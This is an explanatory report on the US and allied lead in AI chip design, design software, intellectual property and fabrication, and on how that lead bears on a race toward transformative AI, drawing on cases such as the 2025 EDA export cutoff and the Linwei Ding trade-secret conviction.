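# The US and allied lead in chip design, fabrication and intellectual property, and what it means for a race to transformative AI

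## What the lead consists of and why chips matter for AI

Modern artificial intelligence runs on specialised computer chips, and only a small group of countries can make the best ones. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of these chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all of them, using machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Chinese firms also design and make AI chips, but their chips are slower and they make far fewer. Since about 2018, researchers and governments have asked whether control over chips gives the United States and its allies a lasting lead in AI itself, and whether such a lead would decide which country first builds AI powerful enough to remake the economy and the balance of power.

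### What AI does with chips

The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called weights. To train it, a program gives the model a piece of text, has it predict what comes next, and then adjusts the weights slightly to make a better prediction more likely. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Nearly all the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip does thousands of those multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. According to *AI Chips*, an April 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the same application can cost tens to thousands of times more to run on older or general-purpose chips.

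Running a trained model also takes chips, but it makes different demands on them than training does. The work has two stages, and a chip can be adequate at one and poor at the other. When a user sends a question, the chip first processes the whole text in one pass, which depends mostly on how fast it can do arithmetic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, and memory speed limits this stage because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for every piece.

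More computing power, or compute, has usually meant more capable models because developers can use it to train a larger model on more data, run more experiments before settling on a design, or let the finished model work longer on each question. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips and reportedly used 25,000 newer, faster chips for GPT-4 three years later. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists the options for companies that run short as tighter limits on customers, higher prices, less research and smaller models.

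Compute is only one input to AI progress. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) lists five: compute, talent, data, insight and money. For the case in which such inputs cannot replace one another, it gives the formula *f*(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = min(*X*, *Y*, *Z*). The scarcest input then sets the limit, so doubling the supply of chips achieves nothing while data or ideas are short. At the opposite extreme, a company could make up for mediocre ideas by buying more chips. Real AI research lies somewhere between, and much of the disagreement over the value of a chip lead is about how well chips can substitute for other inputs.

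### Inside an AI chip

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or a finished device with several dies inside. An AI chip in the second sense has three main parts. The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies, holds the data and feeds it to the logic die. Both sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon with thousands of very fine wires that connect them. The whole assembly is called the package.

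Packages have grown because the size of a single die is limited, so designers place several side by side. Manufacturing equipment limits a logic die to about 850 square millimetres, and large dies are wasteful well before that point because a single defect can ruin one. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is roughly *e*^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die. With one defect per ten square centimetres, about 67% of dies measuring four square centimetres are free of defects, compared with about 45% of those measuring eight. Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation before its current Rubin chips, joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of memory.

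The amount of arithmetic circuitry that fits on a die depends on the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology used to make it. Nodes have names such as "7 nm" or "3 nm", which once referred to a length on the chip but no longer do. Wong and Plummer's *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* describes the names as umbrella terms for successive generations and notes that Intel's 10 nm node roughly matches TSMC's 7 nm node. Transistor density is a more reliable way to compare nodes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, puts TSMC's N3P process at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre and the best mass-production process of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 113 million.

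Analysts compare whole chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a 2022 Nvidia chip. A chip's H100e is its peak operations per second divided by an H100's, adjusted for the bit length of the numbers because 4-bit arithmetic is easier than 8-bit. The usual adjustment, taken from US export rules, multiplies trillions of operations per second by bit length to get total processing performance (TPP). An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Nvidia's B300 reaches 13,500 trillion at 4 bits, which gives it a TPP of 54,000, or roughly 3.4 H100e. The Ascend 950 from Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, reaches 2,000 trillion at 4 bits, or half an H100e.

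These figures are for theoretical peak performance. Epoch AI cautions that the measure excludes memory, software and the links between chips, all of which affect how much of the peak a data centre gets. Nvidia's software is far more mature than Huawei's, so H100e totals probably overstate Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's.

### From a design to a data centre

Work on a Blackwell chip begins in the United States. Nvidia's engineers decide what the chip should do, design its logic and turn that into a physical layout. They use electronic design automation (EDA) software, a field that American firms dominate. They can also license IP cores, ready-made blocks of circuitry that mostly belong to American and British companies. The work takes a year or more and ties the chip to one manufacturer's process, because the layout has to follow rules that the manufacturer supplies.

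The design files then go to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. For nearly every advanced AI chip, the foundry is TSMC, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to CNAS. The raw material is a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across, most likely from a Japanese firm. Machines deposit a thin film on the disc, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light through a patterned plate. Other machines etch the pattern into the film, clean the surface and polish it flat. The cycle repeats for each layer. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing the pattern; American and Japanese firms make most of the other equipment. According to *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), producing a single chip often takes more than 1,000 steps and 70 or more border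 crossings.

Memory is made separately by three large producers, down from more than 20 in the 1990s: Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, which dominate HBM, and the American firm Micron. In Taiwan, TSMC mounts the logic dies and memory stacks on the interposer with a technique it calls Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS). The finished chips go into servers, which are mounted in racks and installed by the thousand racks in data centres. American companies are also the dominant customers. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it in AI infrastructure.

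### Three things people call the US lead

Statistics on the American position in chips can look contradictory, and usually the reason is that they count different things.

Some measures of the lead count what American companies own. On that basis, the United States is far ahead. US firms made 53.4% of world chip sales in 2025, according to a figure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's US lobby, reported by Opportimes (2026). Khan and colleagues also sorted firms by headquarters, and attributed 39% of the value of the whole supply chain to the United States, using 2019 data from before the AI boom.

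The US position is much weaker when measured by chipmaking on American soil. The US share of world chipmaking capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 State of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2025). For logic chips below 10 nm, the kind AI needs, the association's *Semiconductors Power the Modern World* puts the US share at zero in 2022 and projects 28% by 2032. Much of that growth depends on TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona. One factory there is in mass production and a second should follow in the third quarter of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). TSMC has pledged $265 billion in all, though it has no timeline for reaching that sum, according to AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona*.

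A chip isn't always made in the country whose companies own its design or the factory. Nvidia, an American company, owned the design of the first Blackwell wafer from Phoenix, Arizona, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, owned the factory. When TSMC produced the wafer in October 2025, it still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, Jacobs reported in *TSMC produces first Nvidia Blackwell GPU in the US*. In December 2026, Mint's *‘No more wafers’* noted that TSMC still did all its advanced packaging in Asia. A war or blockade around Taiwan would therefore cut American AI companies off from their chips, whatever their share of world sales.

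The lead can also mean what the United States and its allies control together. Khan and colleagues attributed another 53% of the chain's value to Japan, Europe, Taiwan and South Korea and 6% to China, and found the allied group competitive in every segment. This joint position matters most for keeping chips and chipmaking tools from China. To deny China a machine that only a Dutch company makes, for example, the US government needs the Dutch government's agreement or some legal power over the company.

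The division of labour is fairly recent. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) reports that the Pentagon and NASA bought every integrated circuit that American firms produced in 1961 and 1962. Leads in this industry have changed hands within a generation. By the mid-1980s the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon had overtaken American makers of lithography machines, which print the circuits.

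### Transformative AI and the idea of a race

Transformative AI, which some writers call "high-level AI", means AI able to change the economy and the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. Others define it more broadly. Dafoe included any advanced AI that could bring "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power", partly because the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people who saw them. The broader definition helps in spotting such changes early, but the claim that reaching transformative AI first could settle the contest between great powers depends on the narrower one.

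Politicians now routinely speak of a race. The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom* reported a speech on 4 December 2026 in which President Trump said that winning in chips was essential to dominating AI and called it "the contest that will define the 21st century". Dafoe defines a technology race more precisely as a situation with large gains from relative advantage, where each side benefits from being ahead of its rival as well as from having the technology. Such gains tempt each side to sacrifice other things it values, including safety, for a better chance of leading. In AI the competitors are mostly companies, and a state "arrives" at transformative AI when firms within its reach do.

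That definition doesn't require a finish line, and there may not be one. If AI improves gradually and spreads quickly, the rival will have the same abilities some months later, and the leader will have to rebuild its lead every year. "A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead", a 2004 economics paper by Johannes Hörner that Dafoe cites, models a contest of this kind. Dafoe also cites Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the harm that describing AI development as a race can do in itself.

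Some thresholds could still work like a finish line. An AI system good enough to do AI research might improve its successors so fast that rivals a few months behind could never catch up, or a new military capability might let its owner stop everyone else from catching up. Dafoe left open whether transformative AI would arrive gradually or suddenly. Chips matter in either case. If there is such a threshold, the outcome depends on who has more compute in the months before someone crosses it. Otherwise, a compute lead is useful in proportion to its size, and only for as long as its owner keeps paying to maintain it.

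### Where the question came from

Dafoe's agenda appeared in August 2018, when hardware was starting to look decisive. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, had just calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months for about five years. Dafoe asked, but did not answer, how a state or a laboratory might close off assets such as compute, and how much it matters whether the leader is far ahead or is based in the United States or China. He also thought relations between China and the West were relatively cooperative by the standards of past arms races, though he wrote this before the United States imposed sweeping chip controls in 2022.

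CSET's *AI Chips* argued that export controls could work because the supply chain ran through the United States and a few allied democracies. In another CSET paper nine months later, Khan and colleagues rated each country's strength in each segment of the chain. They also identified "chokepoints", which are items that advanced chips require and only the United States and its allies produce. The chokepoints they listed for China included design software, IP cores, leading-edge factories and the best lithography machines. They warned that China was building up quickly in many segments and could try to rearrange the chain in its own favour.

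## Chip design, design software and intellectual property

Khan and colleagues counted design software and IP cores among the chokepoints for China. Both are hard to control because chip designs are files, design tools are programs, and much of the remaining knowledge is in engineers' heads. The American advantage in design, which the law only partly protects, comes mainly from software built up over decades and from access to TSMC's factories.

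### What a chip designer produces

A chip designer's final product is a file that gives the position of every transistor and wire. The work begins with the architecture, which sets how many arithmetic units the chip will have, what kinds of numbers they will handle and how data will reach them. In 2017, for example, Nvidia made its chips better suited to AI by adding tensor cores, circuits that multiply small tables of numbers. A first-generation tensor core multiplied two four-by-four tables in each tick of the chip's clock (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). The answer has 16 entries and each takes four multiplications, so one core did 64 multiplications at a time. Later tensor cores handle larger tables and shorter numbers, down to 4 bits.

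Rivals find it hard to match Nvidia's pace. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of its data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, chips from a designer two years behind would be about 38% as fast as Nvidia's. AMD, an American company and Nvidia's most direct competitor, has narrowed the gap, but not enough to change the market much.

Google and Amazon design AI chips mostly for their own data centres. They know which models the chips will run, and each chip replaces one they would otherwise have to buy from Nvidia. According to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), the big cloud companies' chip programmes have created $15–20 billion of design activity that barely existed five years ago. Much of this work goes through specialist firms such as Broadcom, whose custom-chip group alone spends an estimated $200–500 million a year on design tools,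 licensed blocks and test hardware, which few newcomers could afford.

Chinese firms can design fast chips too. In 2022 the start-up Biren released the BR100, which on paper performed 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against 989 trillion for Nvidia's H100. These figures come from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), whose data also show that the BR100's memory and its links to other chips were only about half as fast as the H100's. Biren needed TSMC to make the BR100, and US restrictions on TSMC's wafers, rather than the chip's design, kept it off the market.

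*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats access to leading factories as a large part of the American and allied lead in design. US law now uses this link between design and fabrication. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, foundries need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

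### Design software and what a designer loses without it

A modern flagship chip has 50 to 200 billion transistors, and a 3 nm process comes with more than 25,000 rules about what a factory can print. Engineers cannot lay out such a chip by hand, so they write code that describes the logic, and a synthesis program turns that code into a network of small standard circuits. A place-and-route program then positions each circuit and draws the wires between them, which takes two or three months of repeated attempts. Other programs check that signals arrive on time, that enough power reaches every part and that the layout obeys the foundry's rules. Sending the finished file to the foundry is called tape-out.

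The whole process takes 12 to 24 months at advanced nodes, and Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that checking that the chip will work takes about 65% of that time. A software company can patch its product after release, but a chip designer who finds a serious bug in finished silicon has to start over, as Harvard Edge's *Week 11 Part 1* (2024) points out. At the leading edge, a second attempt costs $50–100 million and delays the product by 6 to 12 months.

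Three companies sell most of these programs: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, an American business that the German group Siemens bought in 2017. In 2024 they held 31%, 30% and 13% of the world market, or 74% together, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Kundojjala and colleagues put their combined share above 85% in May 2026. Part of the difference comes from Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, the fourth-largest firm, in July 2025. The market for some individual steps is even more concentrated. Synopsys has over 90% of the market for programs that check signal timing, and Siemens has over 85% for those that check layouts against foundry rules.

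Customers seldom switch EDA suppliers, because replacing one program means repeating every later step in the design. Foundries also work with the EDA companies on each new process about two years before production, and they specify which programs customers must use for the final checks. Kundojjala and colleagues doubt that anyone could rebuild such a system from nothing, and cite Mentor Graphics, now Siemens EDA. Mentor was the largest EDA firm in the late 1980s, when it decided to rewrite all its software. The new version was years late and full of bugs, and Mentor fell permanently to third place. This precedent is less discouraging for China because Mentor's customers could switch to Cadence, while a Chinese designer under US sanctions may have no alternative to domestic software.

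A designer cut off from EDA software can lose the use of the programs entirely, because most licences now run for a fixed term and access ends when the customer stops paying. Under the older permanent licences, a customer could keep using an outdated version. An old copy is still useful for an old process, but the designer gets no support for new ones and cannot pass the final checks that a foundry such as TSMC requires.

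How much a Chinese company is harmed by losing American electronic design automation (EDA) software depends on which factory makes its chips. Xiaomi's XRING O1 phone chip reportedly uses a 3 nm process, which requires current design tools, while a company limited to SMIC's older processes needs them much less. Huawei lost its American EDA suppliers after the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2019. TrendForce's *New US EDA Software Ban May Affect China's Advanced IC Design* (2022) cited that precedent when Washington tightened the rules again. Huawei has still kept releasing new AI chips, which is the best evidence that cutting off design software slows a determined company but doesn't stop it.

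### The cutoff of May to July 2025

The three big EDA companies held almost 82% of the Chinese market in 2024, according to a Morgan Stanley figure in TipRanks' *SNPS, CDNS, SIEGY Stocks Rally as U.S. Lifts Software Export Curbs*. In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department ordered them to stop supplying China without a licence. TrendForce reported from an internal memo that Synopsys had told its staff in China that the new rules broadly prohibited sales from 29 May, and had halted all shipments and new orders. Synopsys also withdrew its financial forecasts. Cadence's revenue from China in its 2024 financial year was $550 million, 12% of its total.

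China had ways to respond. Synopsys needed approval from China's antitrust regulator for its $35 billion purchase of Ansys, and the regulator reportedly delayed the deal. China was also slow to approve exports of critical minerals that American manufacturers needed. By mid-June, the American firms had reportedly resumed some sales of IP cores and hardware to China, but still could not sell their core design software there.

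The Commerce Department lifted its restriction on supplying chip design software to China on 2 July, according to Design & Reuse's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens resume EDA supply to China* (2025). Washington had agreed to allow exports of design tools, ethane and jet engines if Beijing approved mineral exports faster. Synopsys expected to restore full service within three business days, and it completed its purchase of Ansys the same month.

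The software ban gave the United States leverage, and it restored China's access in exchange for minerals. But Beijing could also claim that its minerals had worked as leverage, and after five weeks both sides were roughly where they had been before the spring. Because one chip design project takes a year or two, the ban was also too short to show how a lasting one would affect Chinese chip design.

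The American companies may have lost some future customers because of the episode. Synopsys's managers said that companies they could no longer sell to were looking for alternatives, mostly local ones. Excluding Ansys, Synopsys's revenue in China fell by 22% in its 2025 financial year, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. The cutoff's contribution to that decline is unclear, because older restrictions were in force all year and Cadence's Chinese sales beat its own forecast over the same period.

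### Chinese design software by 2026

TrendForce's *China’s EDA Self-Sufficiency Tops 10% in 2024* (2025) estimates that China's EDA industry supplied a little over 10% of the country's needs in 2024. Huawei and local EDA firms built tools for 14 nm and older processes, and Huawei reported in 2023 that it had finished validating them. Tools for newer processes are harder to build because developers learn what to check from factories already running those processes, and China has few such factories. A ban on the most advanced tools would therefore hurt Chinese designers of new processors, but restrictions could help local suppliers of tools for older processes by giving them customers.

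Claims of faster progress since then are difficult to assess. Qiyunfang, a company with links to Huawei, said in October 2025 that more than 20,000 engineers were using its tools, but Xataka's *El último eslabón que le faltaba a Huawei para prescindir de Occidente* reports that nobody has independently confirmed the number. Xataka also describes prototype design software from Peking University for chips that fold their logic into several vertical layers, an approach Huawei hopes will make up for its lack of the best manufacturing machines. Existing programs usually optimise each layer separately and then stack them, while the prototype optimises all the layers together. Its designers report that it shortened the total wiring in test circuits by 30%. A commercial chip will be a more important test, and Huawei aims to match the performance of a 1.4 nm process in 2031.

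In August 2026 Goujon and colleagues still described the United States and its partners as having a monopoly on EDA tools. That description is about right for the newest processes but too strong for older ones, where Chinese suppliers are gaining customers.

### IP cores and instruction sets

Chip designers license IP cores, mainly from Arm, Synopsys and Cadence, for standard jobs such as controlling memory or moving data between chips. The supplier must adapt each core to each manufacturing process, so a licence is worth little if the adapted version is late. For example, Synopsys didn't have its cores ready in time for Intel's 18A process and lost early customers to Cadence.

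A processor core also needs an instruction set, the list of basic commands it can carry out. Software prepared for one instruction set won't run directly on another. Intel and AMD control x86, which most personal computers and servers use. Arm, a British company with a Japanese majority owner, licenses its own instruction set and cores to others. Many customers pay Arm an annual fee to try its designs, then a royalty on each chip once production starts. Nvidia is a customer, and uses Arm's instruction set in Grace, the general-purpose processor it pairs with some of its AI chips.

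AI chips do their main work without the Arm or x86 instruction sets. Nvidia and Huawei each use their own. Arm and x86 matter to an AI data centre because it also needs ordinary processors to load data and assign work to the AI chips. Losing them would be a serious nuisance for China, but it would not take away the AI chips, which do the arithmetic.

RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may use without a fee, offers a way round both. The organisation that maintains it moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 to reassure members worried about trade restrictions, and the US government would struggle to withhold a standard that is already public. Chinese designers have adopted it eagerly. Alibaba introduced a RISC-V server core, the XuanTie C930, in 2025, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads XiangShan, an open-source project for high-performance cores.

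RISC-V only defines the instructions a processor must follow, however. A company still has to design a fast core that executes them, move its software over and find a foundry. A Chinese data centre operator could also replace x86 and Arm processors with RISC-V ones and remain just as dependent on Nvidia's AI chips, because Nvidia said in July 2025 that it would make its software work with RISC-V processors.

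### CUDA and the gap between paper and practice

Nvidia launched its CUDA software in 2007. CUDA lets programmers use the company's chips without controlling each arithmetic unit, and it includes libraries of ready-made routines for the calculations AI needs most. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the toolkits researchers use to write their models, have supported it for years. Developers who run into a problem will usually find that someone else has already solved it.

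Good software brings a chip closer to its theoretical peak, though never past it, because the peak assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy all the time. In practice units often sit idle while they wait for data. A well-written routine fetches the next table of numbers while the chip is still multiplying the last one, and it keeps intermediate results in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units. In a large cluster, software also has to move data between thousands of chips and recover when one fails. A rough formula is

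useful computing power = peak speed × share of peak reached while running × share of time running.

Suppose two clusters have the same peak performance, but one reaches 40% of it and runs 95% of the time, while the other reaches 25% and runs 80% of the time. The first does 1.9 times as much useful work.

CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, dates from 2019. According to Blablová and Rahman, developers often complain that it has bugs, poor documentation and frequent crashes, and Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and other customers to help them move their code. By July 2025, many Chinese companies were running finished models on Huawei chips and saving their Nvidia chips for training.

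There are fewer direct measurements than complaints, and those that Blablová and Rahman cite probably show Nvidia's H100 reaching a larger share of its peak speed than Huawei's Ascend 910C, although their own calculation shows the reverse. In a test of large multiplications, the H100 reached 700–750 trillion operations a second, about 70–75% of its peak. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, found that the 910C performed at about 60% of the H100's level. Blablová and Rahman take 60% of the H100's theoretical peak, which gives the Huawei chip 593 trillion operations a second, or about 80% of its own peak. But DeepSeek was more likely comparing measured speeds, in which case the Huawei chip reached 420–450 trillion, or 56–60% of its peak. Neither estimate covers large clusters, where Blablová and Rahman say Huawei's chips have historically used much less of their potential.

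More than 90% of the 130 Chinese language models that Blablová and Rahman counted from 2017 to 2024 were built using Western hardware. CUDA is one reason, but the figure is weaker evidence of its influence than it appears, because Huawei chips were also scarce and companies that adopted them risked American sanctions.

Google has shown that a company can do without CUDA by building its own chips and the software to run thousands of them together. That took years and a lot of money, and Google could justify the cost because it had so much work for the chips. The big Chinese companies could do something similar, and they have more reason to try as Nvidia chips become harder for them to buy.

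### What the law protects across borders

Intellectual property covers several kinds of protection, some of which are nearly useless once a rival in another country has the technology.

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, and in return the owner has to publish how it works. The patent applies only in the country that granted it. An American patent can help keep an infringing Chinese chip out of the United States, but to stop a Chinese company from making the same chip for data centres in China, the owner needs a Chinese patent and a Chinese court willing to enforce it.

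Copyright formally applies more widely, because treaties oblige nearly every country, including China, to recognise foreign copyrights. It covers Synopsys's programs and Nvidia's libraries. But it protects the code itself, not what the code does, so Huawei can lawfully write its own software for the same calculations, as it did with CANN.

Companies keep much of their most valuable knowledge as trade secrets, including factory recipes, the internal design of a chip and the details of how thousands of chips work together. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes care to keep it secret, and a court order can't remove the knowledge from a foreign rival that has obtained it. Levine and Rosenberg, in *A Long-Term Competitiveness Strategy for US Domestic Semiconductor Technology*, argue that chipmaking is especially vulnerable to theft because it depends heavily on such secrets.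 Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* adds that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thieves, or the companies that benefit, are outside the reach of American courts.

Unwritten know-how has the least legal protection and may be the hardest to copy. An experienced team knows which warnings from a design program it can ignore and why the last version of a chip failed, and much of this is never written down. People can take this knowledge to a new job, but each person knows only part of it. The head of SEIDA, a Chinese EDA start-up, had worked at Siemens EDA and lived in the United States for decades. SEIDA promised a program for correcting optical distortions in chip printing by early 2024, but according to Xataka, little has been heard of it since.

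### Patent counts as a measure of the lead

Patent counts are a poor measure of technological strength. Stanford University's AI Index attributes about 70% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2023 to China, but China trails in AI chips, the software for designing them and the factories that make them.

Counts of AI patents are misleading partly because most of these patents have little to do with chips. They cover methods and applications, such as face recognition and parcel sorting, and a country can hold thousands of them without being able to make a fast processor. A simple total also gives a minor variation the same weight as a fundamental invention. Many Chinese applicants file only in China, where local governments have long rewarded companies and universities for the number of patents they obtain.

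Chip companies also keep some of their best knowledge out of patents, because a patent would publish it. A foundry's recipe for getting more working chips from each wafer is worth more as a secret. Patent counts do show how much effort a country puts into a field and which subjects interest its companies, but what customers pay for and how fast the finished products run are more useful measures of the lead in chips.

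### Theft of AI chip secrets: the Linwei Ding case

Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

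In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The timing weakened the espionage case, because Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure in late 2023, months after copying the files. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

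On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the maximum was ten years for each count, but the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a serious theft. Ding is appealing.

The files could have saved a competitor years of trial and error in connecting and managing large numbers of chips, but they could not have supplied the chips, a foundry to make them or the hundreds of engineers who knew why Google had built its systems that way. The case is therefore poor evidence that theft can close the gap in chips, though it shows how easily one employee could get the plans out of a well-defended company.

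The Ding case also shows the limits of criminal law. American prosecutors could try Ding because Ding lived in the United States, but they had no similar power over companies in China. The government has begun to use sanctions to fill that gap. In February 2026 it used a 2022 law against trade-secret theft for the first time, sanctioning a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

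## Fabrication, lithography and memory

American companies hold most of the lead in chip design, but most of the lead in making chips belongs to companies in allied countries. The main American strengths in manufacturing are Intel, the only US company that still makes advanced processors in its own factories, and the companies that make much of the chipmaking equipment other than lithography machines.

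### How a factory prints a circuit

Lithography sets the shape of each layer that a chip factory, or fab, adds to a wafer. A machine called a scanner projects the pattern from a plate, called a mask, onto the wafer at a quarter of its original size. It can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, which limits a die to about 850 square millimetres. After each exposure, it moves the wafer to the next area, until it has covered the whole wafer. A chemical then washes away the light-sensitive coating, called resist, wherever the light has altered it, uncovering the film beneath for etching.

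How fine the pattern can be depends mainly on the wavelength of the light. The usual formula is

smallest feature = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and *k* covers the other factors in the process. For evenly spaced lines, *k* cannot go below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nm and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. Standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm light and have a numerical aperture of 0.33. If *k* is 0.3 for both, a DUV scanner can print lines as narrow as about 43 nm in one exposure, and an EUV scanner about 12 nm.

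EUV light is hard to produce and handle. Inside ASML's machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns each one into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors come from Zeiss and the laser from Trumpf, both German companies, while an ASML subsidiary in San Diego develops the light source. A new competitor to ASML would also need substitutes for each of these suppliers.

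ASML's newest EUV machines, called High-NA, have a numerical aperture of 0.55, which on the same assumptions allows lines of about 7 nm. Intel bought the first one. TSMC plans to wait until 2030, when its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). A foundry can apparently stay ahead for years without the latest scanners, although TSMC has no plans to give up ordinary EUV.

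### Fine patterns without EUV

A foundry that has only DUV scanners can still make finer patterns by exposing a layer more than once, a technique called multipatterning. In the simplest version, the foundry splits the pattern between two masks, each with every other line. It prints and etches the first set of lines, coats the wafer again, and prints the second set in the gaps. The two sets must line up to within a few nanometres, or some wires will touch their neighbours.

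Another version avoids most of the alignment problem. The fab prints one set of lines, deposits a thin film on both sides of each line, and then removes the original lines. The films remain, leaving twice as many lines as the scanner printed. Doing this twice gives four times as many. The method produces only regular parallel lines, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them into a useful circuit.

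Exposing a layer more than once takes extra machine time and creates more chances for something to go wrong. If ten layers of a chip each need three exposures instead of one, the scanners have to make 30 passes over each wafer for those layers instead of 10. If every extra pass, with its etching and cleaning, ruins 1% of the remaining working dies, the 20 extra passes leave only about 82% of the dies that would otherwise have worked.

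Multipatterning can still make good chips. TSMC used only DUV scanners for its first 7 nm chips in 2018, when EUV machines were still slow and expensive. SMIC now depends on the same approach because export controls keep EUV machines out of China. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than processes equivalent to 5 nm before the end of the decade, because each further step would need more complicated multipatterning, which would lower output and raise costs.

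### Yield and density

Yield, the share of dies that work, is roughly *e*^(−*DA*), where *D* is defect density and *A* is die area, so larger dies have lower yields. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 6.65 square centimetres each, while those in the newer Ascend 950 measure about 4.0. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with about 45% of the smaller ones.

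A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 106 of the larger dies or 176 of the smaller, ignoring waste at the edge. The foundry therefore gets about 28 good large dies or 79 good small ones, and the small ones provide 70% more usable silicon in total. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies because of yield. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

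Assuming 0.2 is probably generous to SMIC. TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process is finally running smoothly* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.2 as the typical range for a mature process. At 0.5, only 4% of the larger dies and 14% of the smaller ones would work.

The formula is only a guide, because the chip's design and the type and distribution of defects also affect yield (International Business Times, *Intel Says 14A Chip Defect Reduction Is Its Best Progress*, 2026). Designers can also build in spare circuits. The die in Nvidia's H100 has 144 blocks of arithmetic units, but the most powerful version uses only 132, so Nvidia can sell many dies with a flaw.

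TSMC's N3P process also packs transistors about twice as densely as SMIC's best process. An eight-square-centimetre die from TSMC could therefore hold about 179 billion transistors, while a four-square-centimetre die from SMIC could hold about 45 billion. Huawei needs larger dies to make up for SMIC's low density, but smaller dies to get an acceptable yield. Joining more small dies in one package helps, but makes assembly more difficult.

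### TSMC, Samsung and Intel

In 2023 Wong and Plummer found that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make processors below 10 nm on a commercial scale. SMIC has since begun mass-producing 7 nm-class chips. TSMC's share of world foundry revenue reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

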